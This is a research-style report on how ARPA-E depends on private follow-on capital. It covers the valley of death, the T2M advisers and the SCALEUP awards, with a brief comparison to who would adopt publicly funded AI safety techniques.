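# ARPA-E's reliance on private follow-on capital, and who would adopt publicly funded AI safety techniques

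## What ARPA-E funds and why it has no customer of its own

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, pays universities, companies and laboratories to work on energy technology that is too early and too risky for private investors. It does no research itself, and it does not buy what the research produces. If a team develops a better battery under an ARPA-E award, somebody else has to pay for the next version, build the factory and find customers. Sometimes a state agency or another federal programme helps, but ARPA-E mostly depends on private investors and companies to do this.

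### Origin and mission

In 2005 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, published *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a report on American competitiveness. Its recommendations included an energy version of DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky research for the Pentagon. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the committee had in mind a very small staff that would turn over every three to four years and have DARPA's freedoms in hiring and contracting. The committee proposed $300 million for the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within five or six years.

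Congress authorised the agency in 2007, in the America COMPETES Act, but appropriated nothing for it until 2009, when it provided $15 million from the ordinary budget and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus. The first call for proposals, in May 2009, drew 3,700 concept papers. The agency encouraged 334 full applications and picked 37 projects, about one for every hundred concept papers. Congress never provided the billion dollars a year that the committee had wanted. It appropriated between $180 million and $306 million annually from 2011 to 2017, and $460 million in each of 2024 and 2025.

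The statute directs the agency to overcome long-term, high-risk technical obstacles to new energy technology. Its original goals were to cut fossil fuel imports and energy-related emissions, improve energy efficiency, and keep the United States ahead in advanced energy technology. According to the National Academies' brief for their second review of the agency, the Energy Act of 2020 added goals for managing radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel, and for making energy infrastructure more resilient, reliable and secure.

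In the statute, Congress also told the agency to work in areas that industry is unlikely to take on by itself, and this instruction matters more here than any of the goals above. The rule is sensible, since there is little point in spending public money on what a company would have paid for anyway. But it also means ARPA-E tends to screen out projects that already have a keen buyer, and then a few years later needs industry to take an interest in the ones it funded.

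A company may refuse to pay to find out whether a new battery chemistry works, but gladly pay for the chemistry once someone has shown that it does. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which defends its budget request to Congress, the Department of Energy attributes industry's reluctance to "technical and financial uncertainty". A research award can directly reduce the technical uncertainty, but its effect on the financial uncertainty is much less clear. If a company stayed away because the product would cost too much or because few people would want it, a successful experiment may change very little.

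### What an award pays for

Since 2009 ARPA-E has provided more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, according to the National Academies' second review, as reported in August in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026). The average is about $2.5 million a project. That probably includes some much larger second-stage awards, but the usual grant is roughly $2 million to $3 million over several years.

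ARPA-E awards most of its money through programmes that each address a particular technical problem and last about three years. A programme director, who usually serves a three-year term, chooses the problem and recommends which projects to fund. The director does not have to follow the reviewers' scores, and can also recommend stopping a project that misses its targets. The law's drafters expected this to happen fairly often, since they were asking for high-risk work. Every three years the agency also runs an OPEN solicitation, which accepts ideas from any area of energy technology. The agency is small, and the department expected it to need up to 63 full-time staff in 2026.

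A team can use $2.5 million to build and test a prototype, or to find out whether a material behaves as theory predicts, but not to build a factory. The National Academies' second review therefore valued the awards for providing technical validation, which lets the agency hand projects over to funders with more money. ARPA-E does not buy the technologies it funds, but it employs Technology-to-Market (T2M) advisers to help prepare the handoff, and since 2019 it has offered larger SCALEUP awards to some technologies it had already funded.

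### The contrast with DARPA

Congress modelled much of ARPA-E on DARPA, including the short terms, the independent programme directors and the exemption from civil service hiring rules, but it could not give ARPA-E a customer like the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Energy Department Research Arm Makes Big Bets on Fusion and Quantum* (2026), a news report on a talk by ARPA-E's director, Conner Prochaska, says that DARPA develops technology for a defined defence customer, while ARPA-E often works with no immediate commercial buyer.

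The Department of Energy has a large budget but spends most of it on other things. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) puts the department's 2026 appropriation at $49.1 billion, of which $25.4 billion went to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part responsible for nuclear warheads. Utilities, carmakers, factories and households, none of which answer to the Secretary of Energy, buy the country's batteries, turbines and heat pumps.

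Two cases show the difference. In 1969 DARPA, then called ARPA, paid a contractor to link computers at four research sites in the western United States. This network, the ARPANET, was the forerunner of the internet. In its first years, its users were mostly researchers the agency was already funding. In 1975 the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the Pentagon's long-distance communications, took over the network and operated it as a working service. In 1983 the Pentagon split off a separate network for its military sites. The ARPANET's first outside customer therefore belonged to the same department as the funder and had its own budget and practical need for the network. The commercial internet came later, after the technology had been in daily use for years.

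Fusion power has taken a different route. ARPA-E invested $134 million in fusion research over twelve years, and Broadband Breakfast credits that spending with attracting $1.5 billion in private capital, though it is hard to know how much of that money would have come anyway. The investors were buying shares in companies, and nobody was yet buying electricity. The first customer to sign a contract was Microsoft, which agreed in 2023 to buy power from a plant that Helion, a company with an early ARPA-E award, planned to have running by 2028. Microsoft is a private firm with its own reasons for wanting electricity, and no one at the Department of Energy could have ordered it to sign.

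DARPA has far more money than ARPA-E, so its customer doesn't explain all of its success. Its 2007 budget was $3.1 billion, about ten times what ARPA-E received in 2017. Having a buyer in the same department also doesn't guarantee success. In 2002 Congress set up the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, modeled on DARPA, to pursue revolutionary technology for the Department of Homeland Security, which buys a lot of equipment. The agency had $38 million in 2007, and the National Academies found that for most of its existence the department had kept it to conventional projects of moderate risk. A buyer in the department does spare an agency from having to find somebody outside government who wants the result, which ARPA-E has to do for nearly every project.

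### Push, pull and the other terms

Writers on innovation policy call the two jobs that DARPA and the Pentagon divide between them *technology push* and *demand-pull*. Technology push lowers the cost of inventing, for example through a research grant or a tax credit for laboratory spending. Demand-pull creates or enlarges the market for an invention, which a government can do by buying the product, subsidising other buyers, or requiring others to buy it. ARPA-E's awards are technology push. The agency can advise a company on how to find customers, but it cannot require a utility to install anything, and it has no money set aside for purchases.

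How far push can carry a technology depends on where the technology starts. Engineers often describe this with a *technology readiness level*, or TRL, a nine-step scale that began at NASA and runs from a basic principle that someone has observed (1) to a system proven in operation (9). A chemist's result with a new electrolyte would sit near the bottom, and a battery that has worked on the grid for some years would sit at the top. The Department of Energy classed three-quarters of ARPA-E's 2026 money as applied research and the rest as experimental development, with nothing for basic research or construction. That suggests its projects begin a little above the bottom of the scale and usually stop well short of the top. People in the field call the next stretch, after the research grant ends and before commercial finance begins, the valley of death.

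Two more terms are easy to confuse. *Follow-on funding* is money that a project receives from others, such as investors, a state or another federal programme, after its ARPA-E award takes effect. The commercial part of it is *private follow-on*. An *adopter* is whoever puts a technique into regular use, whether or not they pay for it. If a venture capital fund backs a battery company, the fund supplies follow-on funding, and the utility that runs the battery every day is the adopter. The distinction matters for judging ARPA-E because follow-on funding is much easier to count than use. By the National Academies' count, companies that came out of ARPA-E projects have raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the technology is in use.

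### The budget at the end of 2026

ARPA-E's own funding has become less secure. The Trump administration requested $200 million for the agency in the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, 57 per cent less than the year before. Congress made a smaller cut, appropriating $350 million in an act that the president signed on January 23, 2026.

For 2027 the administration has requested $200.292 million, 43 per cent below the 2026 level. Project funding would fall by a larger share, from $310 million to about $160 million, because the request keeps the agency's running costs at $40 million. At the historical average of $2.5 million per award, that would pay for roughly 64 awards instead of 124. The department still plans an OPEN solicitation in 2027, some further SCALEUP funding and up to two new focused programmes.

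Congress again seems inclined to give more than the administration wants. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $300 million, which is still $50 million less than in 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported in June. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own energy and water bill on November 12. Neither committee's proposal sets the agency's budget until both chambers agree on a law. For now, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, told a conference in October that he expected it to pass before that date, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More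 Than House on NNSA, EM*.

A larger appropriation would let ARPA-E fund more prototypes and perhaps develop a few of them further, but it would not give the agency a customer. Even with the billion dollars a year that the 2005 committee proposed, a finished ARPA-E project would still need a company or utility that wanted it.

Public funders of AI safety research are in a similar position. They pay for *safety techniques*, meaning methods, tools or tests that are supposed to make an AI system behave as intended or to show whether it does. Many of these techniques would matter most at the *frontier developers*, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A government agency that funds a new way of testing such a model does not normally train one, and cannot put the test into regular use by itself. Unlike in energy, a developer can adopt a published method without buying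 anything, so a technique might spread without an investor, but it might equally sit unused because nobody stands to earn anything from it. Both fields face the question of who will put a publicly funded technique into use when the funder cannot. ARPA-E has been working on that question since 2009, so this report starts with the energy record.

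## Why new technologies stall after the grant ends: the valley of death and the Darwinian sea

When an ARPA-E award ends, a team usually has a prototype, some test data and no sales. Some teams find a backer, but many don't, and writers on innovation disagree about why. Some say nobody funds this stage. Others say there is plenty of money, but investors can't tell which inventions deserve it. A few say investors stay away because nobody has promised to buy the product. Each group therefore recommends a different use of public funds.

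### The valley of death

In February 1997 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, asked the House Committee on Science to draw up a long-range science policy for the country. The chairman gave the study to his vice chairman, Vernon Ehlers, according to the committee's *Background and Introduction* to the resulting report. When the report came out in September 1998, Physics World's *US looks to unlock the future in science* described Ehlers as a physics professor turned politician.

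Ehlers helped make the phrase "valley of death" familiar in Washington, but he did not invent it. *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*, the House Committee on Science's chapter on industry, mentions it as a name already in use for the gap between federally funded basic research and the applied work that companies pay for. The committee thought the gap was widening because global competition and impatient shareholders were pushing companies towards research with quick returns, while the government, short of money, was concentrating on basic science.

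The committee's remedies were mostly indirect. It wanted tax policies that would help start-ups raise capital, a permanent research tax credit in place of one that Congress had to keep renewing, and more partnerships among states, universities and firms. It opposed federal grants to carry technologies across the gap, arguing that they would take money from basic research and that the gap was too large for the government to close. It also held that "the market is the best selector of new technologies." Supporters of bridge grants, such as ARPA-E's SCALEUP awards, have since adopted the committee's metaphor for the gap, even though the committee opposed such grants.

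*Bridging the Valley of Death* (Murphy and Edwards, 2003) plots the financial version of the valley as a curve showing an energy start-up's cash flow over time. Murphy worked at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, and Edwards was a venture capital investor. While the firm is creating its technology, it spends fairly little, and public grants cover much of the cost. Then it starts to build full-sized prototypes, hire engineers and look for customers. Spending rises while the firm still has almost no sales, so the curve drops. The grants also run out at about this point, because public agencies regard commercialisation as industry's job. The curve rises sharply only once sales grow quickly, and a firm that runs out of cash before then closes, however good its technology is.

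Investors seldom step in at the bottom of the curve. Murphy and Edwards explained why with a second curve, which shows the discount rate that investors apply to allow for risk. An investor who expects a firm to be worth V in t years, and wants a yearly return of r, values it today at V/(1 + r)^t. Suppose a firm might be worth $100 million in six years. An investor who demands 50 per cent a year, because nobody knows yet whether the product will work, values it at about $9 million. If the firm needs $10 million now, it couldn't raise that much from this investor even by selling every share. Once the risk has fallen and investors accept 20 per cent, the same firm is worth about $33 million, and the founders can raise $10 million by selling less than a third of it. Venture capitalists therefore prefer to wait for solid first sales, which the firm can't make until somebody has funded the product.

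Energy firms need much more money than software firms to get through this period. Murphy and Edwards estimated that $1 million could take many software ideas a long way towards the market, while an energy technology could often need ten to a hundred times as much, or more. They also cited a finding that 90 per cent of new ventures that fail to attract venture capital close within three years. That figure is weaker evidence for the valley of death than it looks, because venture capitalists try to avoid firms they expect to close.

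### The Darwinian sea

Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and former chief scientist of IBM, testified to the committee during Ehlers's study. Four years after the report, he and the economist Philip Auerswald published *Between Invention and Innovation* (2002), a study for the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program. They reproduced Ehlers's drawing of the valley but objected that it suggested barren land. They instead saw a sea full of "big fish and little fish contending", with inventions, firms and investors all struggling to survive.

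They estimated that of the $266 billion Americans spent on research and development in 1998, between $5 billion and $37 billion went to the stage between an invention and a validated business case. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on what is counted. The money came mainly from large companies, the federal government and angel investors, who are wealthy individuals investing their own money. Venture capital funds supplied only a small part, although in February 2002 they held about $75 billion in commitments they had not yet invested, and a few well-known funds were returning money to their backers. Yet entrepreneurs kept reporting that sums between $200,000 and $2 million were very hard to raise.

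Branscomb and Auerswald concluded that much of the apparent shortage of money was a failure to match investors with inventors. Early on, no one can reliably predict what a product will cost or how large its market will be. To judge a project, an investor needs someone who understands the technology and someone who has built a new market in that industry, and such people are scarce. The inventor knows more than the investor and has an incentive to sound confident. Sometimes the inventor can't prove what an idea is worth without revealing the idea itself.

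The need for trust makes this harder, because the technologist and the investor must each rely on the other's word about matters that only the other understands. The technologist has staked a reputation on the invention and cares about what is new in it, while the investor is usually risking other people's money and is content to earn a return from something else. Academic inventors also have little career incentive to spend years turning a laboratory demonstration into a reliable product at a known cost.

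Branscomb and Auerswald also described a lack of infrastructure, which neither money for the firm nor a better introduction to investors would fix. Their example was a hydrogen car, which is of little use without a network of filling stations. A new technology can also lack suppliers of unusual parts, trained repair staff and production machinery. A BP Solar manager told one of their workshops that his company had to develop its own manufacturing equipment, which added time and cost.

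The unspent $75 billion is limited evidence against the valley. It shows that investors had money, but not that spending it on early technology would have been wise, or that they ever meant to do so. Branscomb and Auerswald acknowledged that holding their workshops in early 2001, before venture investment fell sharply, may have made information look like the bigger problem. They also thought it would be extremely difficult to prove a funding gap in the economist's sense, meaning less investment than would be best for society. One would need to know the supply of money, the demand for it and the social benefit of each project. The following year, the journal article *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas* (Auerswald and Branscomb, 2003) examined how Americans finance this transition. Both images in its title have stayed in use.

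### From one valley to two

Energy writers later split the valley in two. The Breakthrough Institute, a California research group, described both parts in *Bridging the Clean Energy Valleys of Death*. In the early "technological" valley, a firm has a laboratory result but can't pay for a working prototype. In the later "commercialisation" valley, it has a working prototype but can't pay for the first full-scale plant.

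Costs vary a lot by technology, but moving from prototype to factory can multiply them by a hundred. The entrepreneurs in Branscomb and Auerswald's study had trouble raising up to $2 million, and an average ARPA-E award is $2.5 million. Murphy and Edwards estimate that taking an energy technology towards the market costs between $10 million and $100 million. A first factory can cost hundreds of millions. In 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt two years later, to build one.

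A different kind of investor is also missing at each stage. A venture fund can afford a prototype, but a factory may cost more than the whole fund. A bank can afford the factory, but it earns only interest if the factory succeeds and may lose its loan if the factory fails, so it prefers designs that already work elsewhere. The Clean Energy Group, a non-profit, argued in 2010 that banks are badly placed to finance large projects using new technology even when credit is easy. A later paper, *The Valley of Death and the Business of Asset Management*, found the problem still unsolved and attributed it to investors dividing their money into silos that clean energy projects have trouble fitting.

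If risk keeps banks from financing a new kind of plant, someone else could take on part of that risk. The energy research firm BNEF suggested "efficacy insurance", in which private insurers and the government would share the cost if the plant failed to perform. That might persuade a bank that the plant will work as promised, but the bank would still want to know who will buy what the plant makes.

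### The missing customer

Politicians often call for an energy programme modelled on the US projects that quickly built the atomic bomb and put Americans on the Moon. In *Will the search for new energy technologies require a new R&D mission agency?*, William Bonvillian (2007), who had advised Branscomb and Auerswald on their study, pointed out that both projects had a single customer with a very large budget, the government, so neither had to persuade the public to buy its product.

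A few years later, Bonvillian and Van Atta compared the two agencies in detail in *ARPA-E and DARPA*. They found that DARPA has created buyers itself, besides relying on the military as a first market. In one programme, it funded university work on powerful desktop computers for designing chips, from which Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics grew. DARPA then urged the researchers to commercialise the machines and helped other researchers it was funding to acquire them. The early firms had paying users almost at once, and those users designed better chips that went into later machines.

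The Department of Energy's applied research offices can pay for further development of an ARPA-E project, but Bonvillian and Van Atta did not consider them a market. They suggested using the Pentagon as one, since it had 500 installations and 300,000 buildings to heat, cool and light. When they wrote, the Energy and Defense departments had signed an agreement and started two joint projects, but most other cooperation was still only under discussion. They also warned against an overly optimistic view of DARPA, which was finding it harder to get its technologies adopted as the military replaced its ships and aircraft more slowly.

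A good energy technology can lack customers partly because it usually enters an old industry. Economists use the term *induced innovation* for when a firm spots an opening in a market and invents something to fill it, and this mostly produces small improvements to existing products. A radically new battery has to replace something that already works. Its electricity is no different from an old battery's, so a utility has little reason to pay extra for it. Most new energy technologies are also components, which have to fit into systems that established companies control. And a firm can't build a track record on cost or efficiency until somebody buys its product, while Bonvillian and Van Atta noted that lacking one is a serious barrier to selling new technologies.

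### One battery firm, three remedies

Suppose four chemists leave a university with a new battery for the electricity grid. They have spent a $2.5 million ARPA-E award, and their best cells have survived 1,000 charges in the laboratory. Now they want $15 million for a pilot production line, which would make batteries large enough for a utility to test. After that they would need about $200 million for a factory. No one has agreed to pay for either.

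If the problem is a valley of death, the remedy is a bridge grant. The government pays the $15 million, the firm runs its batteries at a substation for two years, and everybody learns what the batteries cost to make. Investors who were only waiting for those results can then pay for the factory. But they may still refuse, in which case the grant has only moved the firm from the technological valley to the edge of the commercialisation valley, and the firm has more employees to lay off than it did before.

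A funder who believes in the Darwinian sea would start with something cheaper, such as paying an independent laboratory to repeat the 1,000-charge test and introducing the chemists to a manager who has sold equipment to utilities. Murphy and Edwards recommended several measures of this kind, including early contact with investors and funding that depends on business milestones as well as technical ones. If the laboratory confirms the result, an investor who had ignored the firm may reconsider. The funder would also count it as a good outcome if the cells failed in summer heat, since the chemists could close the firm or license what they had learned, and the public would have saved most of the $15 million.

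Now suppose that the battery works and investors believe it, but the price is too high. Batteries from the first factory would cost $200 for each kilowatt-hour of storage, while established ones sell for $120. The chemists expect to get below $100 as they gain manufacturing experience, but no utility wants to pay the higher price in the meantime. A public agency could guarantee a buyer by signing a contract for 1.5 million kilowatt-hours of storage at $200, on condition that the batteries pass an agreed test. A bank could take the contract's $300 million in sales into account when the firm applies for a loan. The agency would pay $120 million more than it would for ordinary batteries, and nothing if the new ones failed the test. Such a promise is called an advance market commitment when it is made before the product exists.

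BNEF described a version for power plants. Developers using similar technologies would bid against one another, and the lowest bidders would win publicly supported contracts to sell their electricity, possibly at above-market prices. Competition would hold down the cost to the public, but it would favour firms that are nearly ready to build and do little for a small team still testing cells in the lab.

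The remedies therefore suit different stages of the firm's life. A promised $300 million contract does not pay for the pilot line, and without that line the firm may never reach the test. But a pilot line won't create a utility willing to pay $200. Asking the investors who declined is one practical way to tell which diagnosis applies. Better information might change their minds if they never understood the chemistry, but another research grant probably won't if they understood it, believed the data and still saw no buyer.

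### Whether a stalled project is a loss

Some firms run out of money because their product costs too much or a competitor has a better one, though people who talk about a valley of death tend to count every firm that fails to cross as a casualty. Hargadon (2010), in *Into the Valley of Death*, objected that public finance can keep such firms alive longer without curing the poor planning that got them into trouble. "Money hides more bad decisions than it cures," he wrote. Murphy and Edwards favoured helping start-ups, but they too had met founders who were excellent at winning government money and badly prepared for competition. ARPA-E funds risky projects on purpose, so many of them ought to stop before anyone builds a $200 million factory for them.

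But stopping projects is useful only when the right ones stop. Branscomb and Auerswald, who proposed the image of natural selection, judged the market for early risk capital inefficient because investors know too little about what they are choosing. They also wrote that survival goes to "the creative, the agile, the persistent", which are qualities of founders more than of technologies. A stubborn founder can keep a mediocre battery chemistry going for years, while a better one stalls because the professor who found it didn't want to run a company. Even a well-informed investor looks only at profit, and neighbours don't pay a battery firm for the cleaner air they breathe when its battery allows a coal plant to close.

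Both sides have a point, and deciding between them requires knowing why each project stalled, not just how many did. If a prototype fails its test or its estimated cost is far too high, the funder has learned something and should usually let the project go. If the firm runs out of money before anyone does the test, nobody knows whether the technology was worth building.

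## How the Tech-to-Market staff and the SCALEUP awards work

ARPA-E's Technology-to-Market (T2M) advisers work with teams during their first award, and SCALEUP then gives a few technologies a second, larger one. The advisers started in about 2011, before SCALEUP. The National Academies explained that ARPA-E added them because its teams, unlike DARPA's, have no ready buyer.

### From programme design to handoff

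ARPA-E considers commercial questions before it picks any team. While designing a programme, the director consults scientists and people from industry, and may set a cost target alongside the performance targets. In MOSAIC, a 2014 solar programme, for example, one type of panel had to harvest more than 30 per cent of the sun's energy and cost less than $125 a square metre to make. The T2M advisers are supposed to add a business view to the directors' thinking. Most trained in science or engineering and later moved into business, and the agency prefers people who have worked on real products and in manufacturing.

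After ARPA-E selects a team, an adviser helps negotiate commercial milestones alongside the technical ones, and the team writes a Tech-to-Market (T2M) plan. In *ARPA-E Technology-to-Market Overview*, a set of slides for project teams, Radhakrishnan and Ridley (2023) summed up the purpose as "If it works… will it matter?" They told each team to put one member with business or licensing experience in charge of the plan and to bring that person to every project review, and they called the first six months critical. Since 2015, programme directors have rated each project's commercial progress green, yellow or red every quarter, as they already did for its technical work, cost and schedule.

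Much of the early work is *techno-economic analysis*, which estimates what a product would cost to make at commercial scale and which parts of the design account for that cost. The four battery chemists from the previous section, for example, hope to get below $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage. If the analysis shows that one metal in the electrode would account for $60 of that, they can look for a substitute while they are still choosing materials, rather than a year later, when they might have to redesign the whole cell.

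The team also has to find out what customers want, which is called customer discovery. Radhakrishnan and Ridley advised teams to contact potential customers right away and ask about their problems before trying to sell anything. A utility might tell the chemists that it worries more about fires than about how many charges a battery survives, and the chemists would then change what they test. The first customers may also come from a different industry than the team planned for. The slides give the example of algae, which can go into nutritional supplements and pharmaceuticals first, and they list commodity fuel as the eventual market, with a question mark.

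Teams need to deal with patents early because investors will want to know who owns the invention. Before the award begins, ARPA-E and the team agree on how to handle intellectual property. After reporting an invention made during the project, the team has two years to decide whether to keep ownership. If it keeps ownership, it can license the patent to an established manufacturer, set up a joint venture or try to make the product itself, and the adviser helps it choose.

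ARPA-E's job notice for an adviser to SCALEUP teams, *Technology-to-Market Advisor, Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy technologies with Untapped Potential*, also lists building a network of investors, companies and officials and helping teams plan how to raise money from them. Possible sources include private investment, loans, philanthropy and other government grants. In 2017, the National Academies found that advisers learned about most potential funders through their own networking, and that cooperation with other parts of the Department of Energy was informal. After one ARPA-E programme on carbon capture, the department's Office of Fossil Energy reviewed the results and funded three of the 15 projects, but a representative of that office described coordination with ARPA-E as "poor and partial".

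The team usually already owns its results when the award ends, so ARPA-E has little to hand over. The work moves to its next stage if the team can persuade an investor, a company or another public office to pay for it.

### The limits of advice

An adviser can warn the chemists that no utility will pay $200 for storage it can buy for $120, but can't lower the price or sign a purchase contract. Advisers also can't spend much time on any one team. ARPA-E had 13 advisers when the National Academies reviewed it and roughly 240 active projects at the end of 2015, or about 18 projects per adviser.

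The short length of awards is a more serious limit. Most last about three years, but a National Academies committee noted that a new energy technology typically takes several decades to get from discovery to wide use. The committee thought it unreasonable to expect a project to go from concept to market during its award. A team may therefore have to write a plan for customers it won't meet for ten years, in a market that will have changed by then. The committee worried in particular that milestones for attracting investors could burden very early projects before anyone knew whether the technology worked.

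Small, young companies, especially those that had come out of universities, told the committee that T2M worked well for them. Companies that already knew how to develop and sell products said it added little. One would expect this difference if the advisers mainly supply business knowledge, which the experienced companies already had. The evidence came from case studies and interviews, and the committee said it had too little data to measure the advisers' effect on projects.

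The committee recommended that ARPA-E rethink T2M to fit the different needs of its teams. Full plans could be optional, and help could go mainly to teams likely to benefit, such as academics. Other teams would only have to describe possible products once they could show that the technology was feasible. The agency could also give teams more information on matters such as regulatory risk. The committee warned against expanding T2M too far, and noted that ARPA-E regarded the effort as a continuing experiment.

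ARPA-E does not seem to have adopted the idea of optional plans, at least not everywhere. In October 2023 Radhakrishnan and Ridley were still telling teams to complete a plan and carry it out. The agency has done more to match advice to a team's stage. For SCALEUP it wants an adviser with at least 15 years of work experience, preferably including commercial projects with budgets above $10 million. The adviser helps choose the winners and oversee their projects, and also coaches the winning teams.

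Advisers with a business background may also matter more now than in 2017. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the National Academies' news release on their second review, reports that a large majority of programme directors have never worked at a start-up. Hiring has shifted towards people late in their careers and people from national laboratories.

### What a SCALEUP applicant needs

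Coaching does not pay for a pilot production line. ARPA-E acknowledged this problem in *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential 2023* (2023), the notice that invited applications for the programme's second main round. The agency also worried that foreign companies could pick up stalled inventions that American taxpayers had paid for.

SCALEUP is open only to inventions first conceived or first made to work under an earlier ARPA-E award. The original team can apply, and so can a company that has bought or licensed the invention, so a professor can hand the work to a manufacturer. Every applicant needs an early prototype that has worked in a controlled setting.

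Every full application must also name at least one *commercialisation partner*, such as a potential customer, supplier, manufacturer or distributor, and include a letter of intent from it. ARPA-E prefers a partner who can speak for the eventual customer. The partner must take an active part in the project, and may contribute money, intellectual property or a place to test the equipment. The requirement goes further than customer discovery in a first award, where a team can satisfy its adviser by talking to utilities. However, a letter that states an intent to help with a trial doesn't commit the partner to buy the product.

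A *financial partner*, such as a venture capital fund, provides money for the applicant's share of the costs and does no research. Applicants don't need one, but ARPA-E takes a committed financial partner into account when it chooses the winners.

Teams have to pay part of the cost. For an ordinary award the minimum is usually 5, 10 or 20 per cent, while the standard SCALEUP rate in 2023 was 33.3 per cent, with a lower rate for some applicants. ARPA-E lets winners put off their contribution for about the first year. One former programme director told the National Academies in 2017 that cost sharing shows whether companies are genuinely interested, but another thought that it brought few benefits and discouraged companies from applying.

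The projects run for about three years, with measurable milestones every quarter. Some of these are "go/no-go" milestones, and if a team misses one of them, ARPA-E can renegotiate the project's goals, suspend the award or end it.

### One award, worked through

Suppose the battery chemists apply under the 2023 rules for help with their $15 million pilot line. Their share is a third, so they ask ARPA-E for $10 million and have to find $5 million. A utility agrees to be their commercialisation partner and offers a substation for testing the batteries. A venture fund writes a letter promising the $5 million.

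If the project spends $5 million a year for three years, ARPA-E pays for all of the first year. The chemists then pay their whole $5 million over the second and third years, which is half of the $10 million the project spends in those years.

| | Total spending | ARPA-E pays | The firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Year 2 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
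| Year 3 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Whole project | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |

The delay lets the venture fund wait to pay until the chemists have a year of results from the pilot line. If the first batteries fail a go/no-go test, ARPA-E can stop the project after spending $5 million, and the fund may have lost nothing. If they pass, the investment is less risky than it would have been a year earlier, so the fund should accept a lower return, as Murphy and Edwards's curves would suggest.

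To apply in the 2023 round, the chemists would also have needed to submit a concept paper, a 20-page technical proposal and a six-minute video, and give an oral presentation lasting up to three hours. ARPA-E published the notice in June 2023 and expected to sign agreements in August 2024, about 14 months later. A start-up whose first award had just ended would have had to pay its staff from another source in the meantime.

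If everything goes well, the chemists finish with a working pilot line, two or three years of data and a utility that knows their product, but they still need $200 million for a factory and someone to buy what it makes.

### The record so far

The first SCALEUP round had a Fast Track worth about $24 million and a later set of awards worth about $47 million. ITIF, a Washington think tank, put the total at $70 million for ten projects by January 2021, chosen from 22 semifinalists. That is an average of about $7 million per project, but individual awards ranged from $2.5 million to $19.9 million.

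One recipient, LongPath, makes equipment that continuously monitors oil and gas sites for methane leaks. Its case, described in Canary Media's *ARPA-E's new focus*, shows why a working prototype can be hard to sell. Oil and gas companies had been relying on periodic inspections, which can miss a large leak for months. Pilot projects under LongPath's first ARPA-E award provided evidence that continuous monitoring could cut leaks much further. But it might cost a little more, and few companies were in the habit of buying such a service, so LongPath also had to build a market for it.

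In 2024 ARPA-E awarded about $63 million in a second round. It had expected to spend roughly $100 million when it issued the notice, although the notice allowed it to award less.

The agency then replaced separate rounds with SCALEUP Ready, which takes applications continuously, so start-ups no longer have to wait years for the next round. According to Grantable's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*, a database copy of the announcement, awards range from $5 million to $20 million and the programme stays open until September 2029. R&D World reported allocations of $50 million each for 2025 and 2026.

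The 2026 recipients work in very different fields. Lithios is developing an electrochemical process for extracting lithium from low-grade American brines. Deep Isolation will use its award to expand production of a canister system for storing, transporting and permanently disposing of nuclear waste. Thea Energy is a fusion company. Deep Isolation's market differs from a lithium producer's because government decisions about nuclear waste may matter as much as anything private investors do.

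### The proposal to triple the money

The National Academies' second review, published in August 2026, strongly endorsed SCALEUP. Lowry reported that the committee wanted Congress to raise the programme's funding from roughly $40 million to $120 million a year. The committee called SCALEUP a critical source of money for companies on their way to market and found that energy companies at that stage had few alternatives.

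Awards range from $5 million to $20 million, so $40 million pays for two to eight projects a year, and $120 million would pay for six to 24. The committee wanted the money added to ARPA-E's existing budget. Taking $120 million out of the roughly $160 million requested for projects in 2027 would leave about $40 million for new research, and within a few years there would be far fewer inventions to scale up.

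In the statement of task, the National Academies specifically asked the committee to judge how well SCALEUP speeds technologies from prototype to deployment. The committee's best-known comparison, between companies that won ARPA-E awards and applicants that did not, covers the agency's awards in general, so it can't show how much a second award adds for a company that has already had one. SCALEUP is also young. A company that won in 2020 and finished its project in 2023 has had three years to build and fill a factory, which is not long for energy hardware.

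ARPA-E paid for the review, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One was a partner in a firm that invests in clean energy companies, including some with ARPA-E funding. The other managed staff at a national laboratory who held ARPA-E grants. The Academies said they had looked for people with the same experience and no conflict, and found none. The funding and the conflicts don't refute the proposal, but they give outsiders some reason to want project-by-project results before the budget is tripled.

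### Whether the money goes to firms that don't need it

Thea Energy won its SCALEUP award just after raising $100 million from private investors. These awards are worth at most $20 million, so Thea's was at most a fifth of what it had just raised, and taxpayers might reasonably ask why the company needed it.

The rules make such cases likely. ARPA-E wants winners who are well positioned for private investment, requires them to find a third of the cost, and gives credit to applicants who already have an investor. Yet the agency must by law work where industry is unlikely to act alone, and applicants for its ordinary awards have to explain why other funders won't support them. A firm can satisfy both demands if investors are willing to join in but would not have paid for the work by themselves.

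ARPA-E can reasonably reply that an interested investor is useful evidence that a technology could reach the market. If nobody will invest even after a successful prototype, a second grant will probably just postpone the technology's failure. A large private round doesn't prove that investors would have paid for this particular project. They may want the company to spend their money on its next machine rather than on a manufacturing study that would help later. ARPA-E also reserves its largest awards for applicants facing significant product and market risk.

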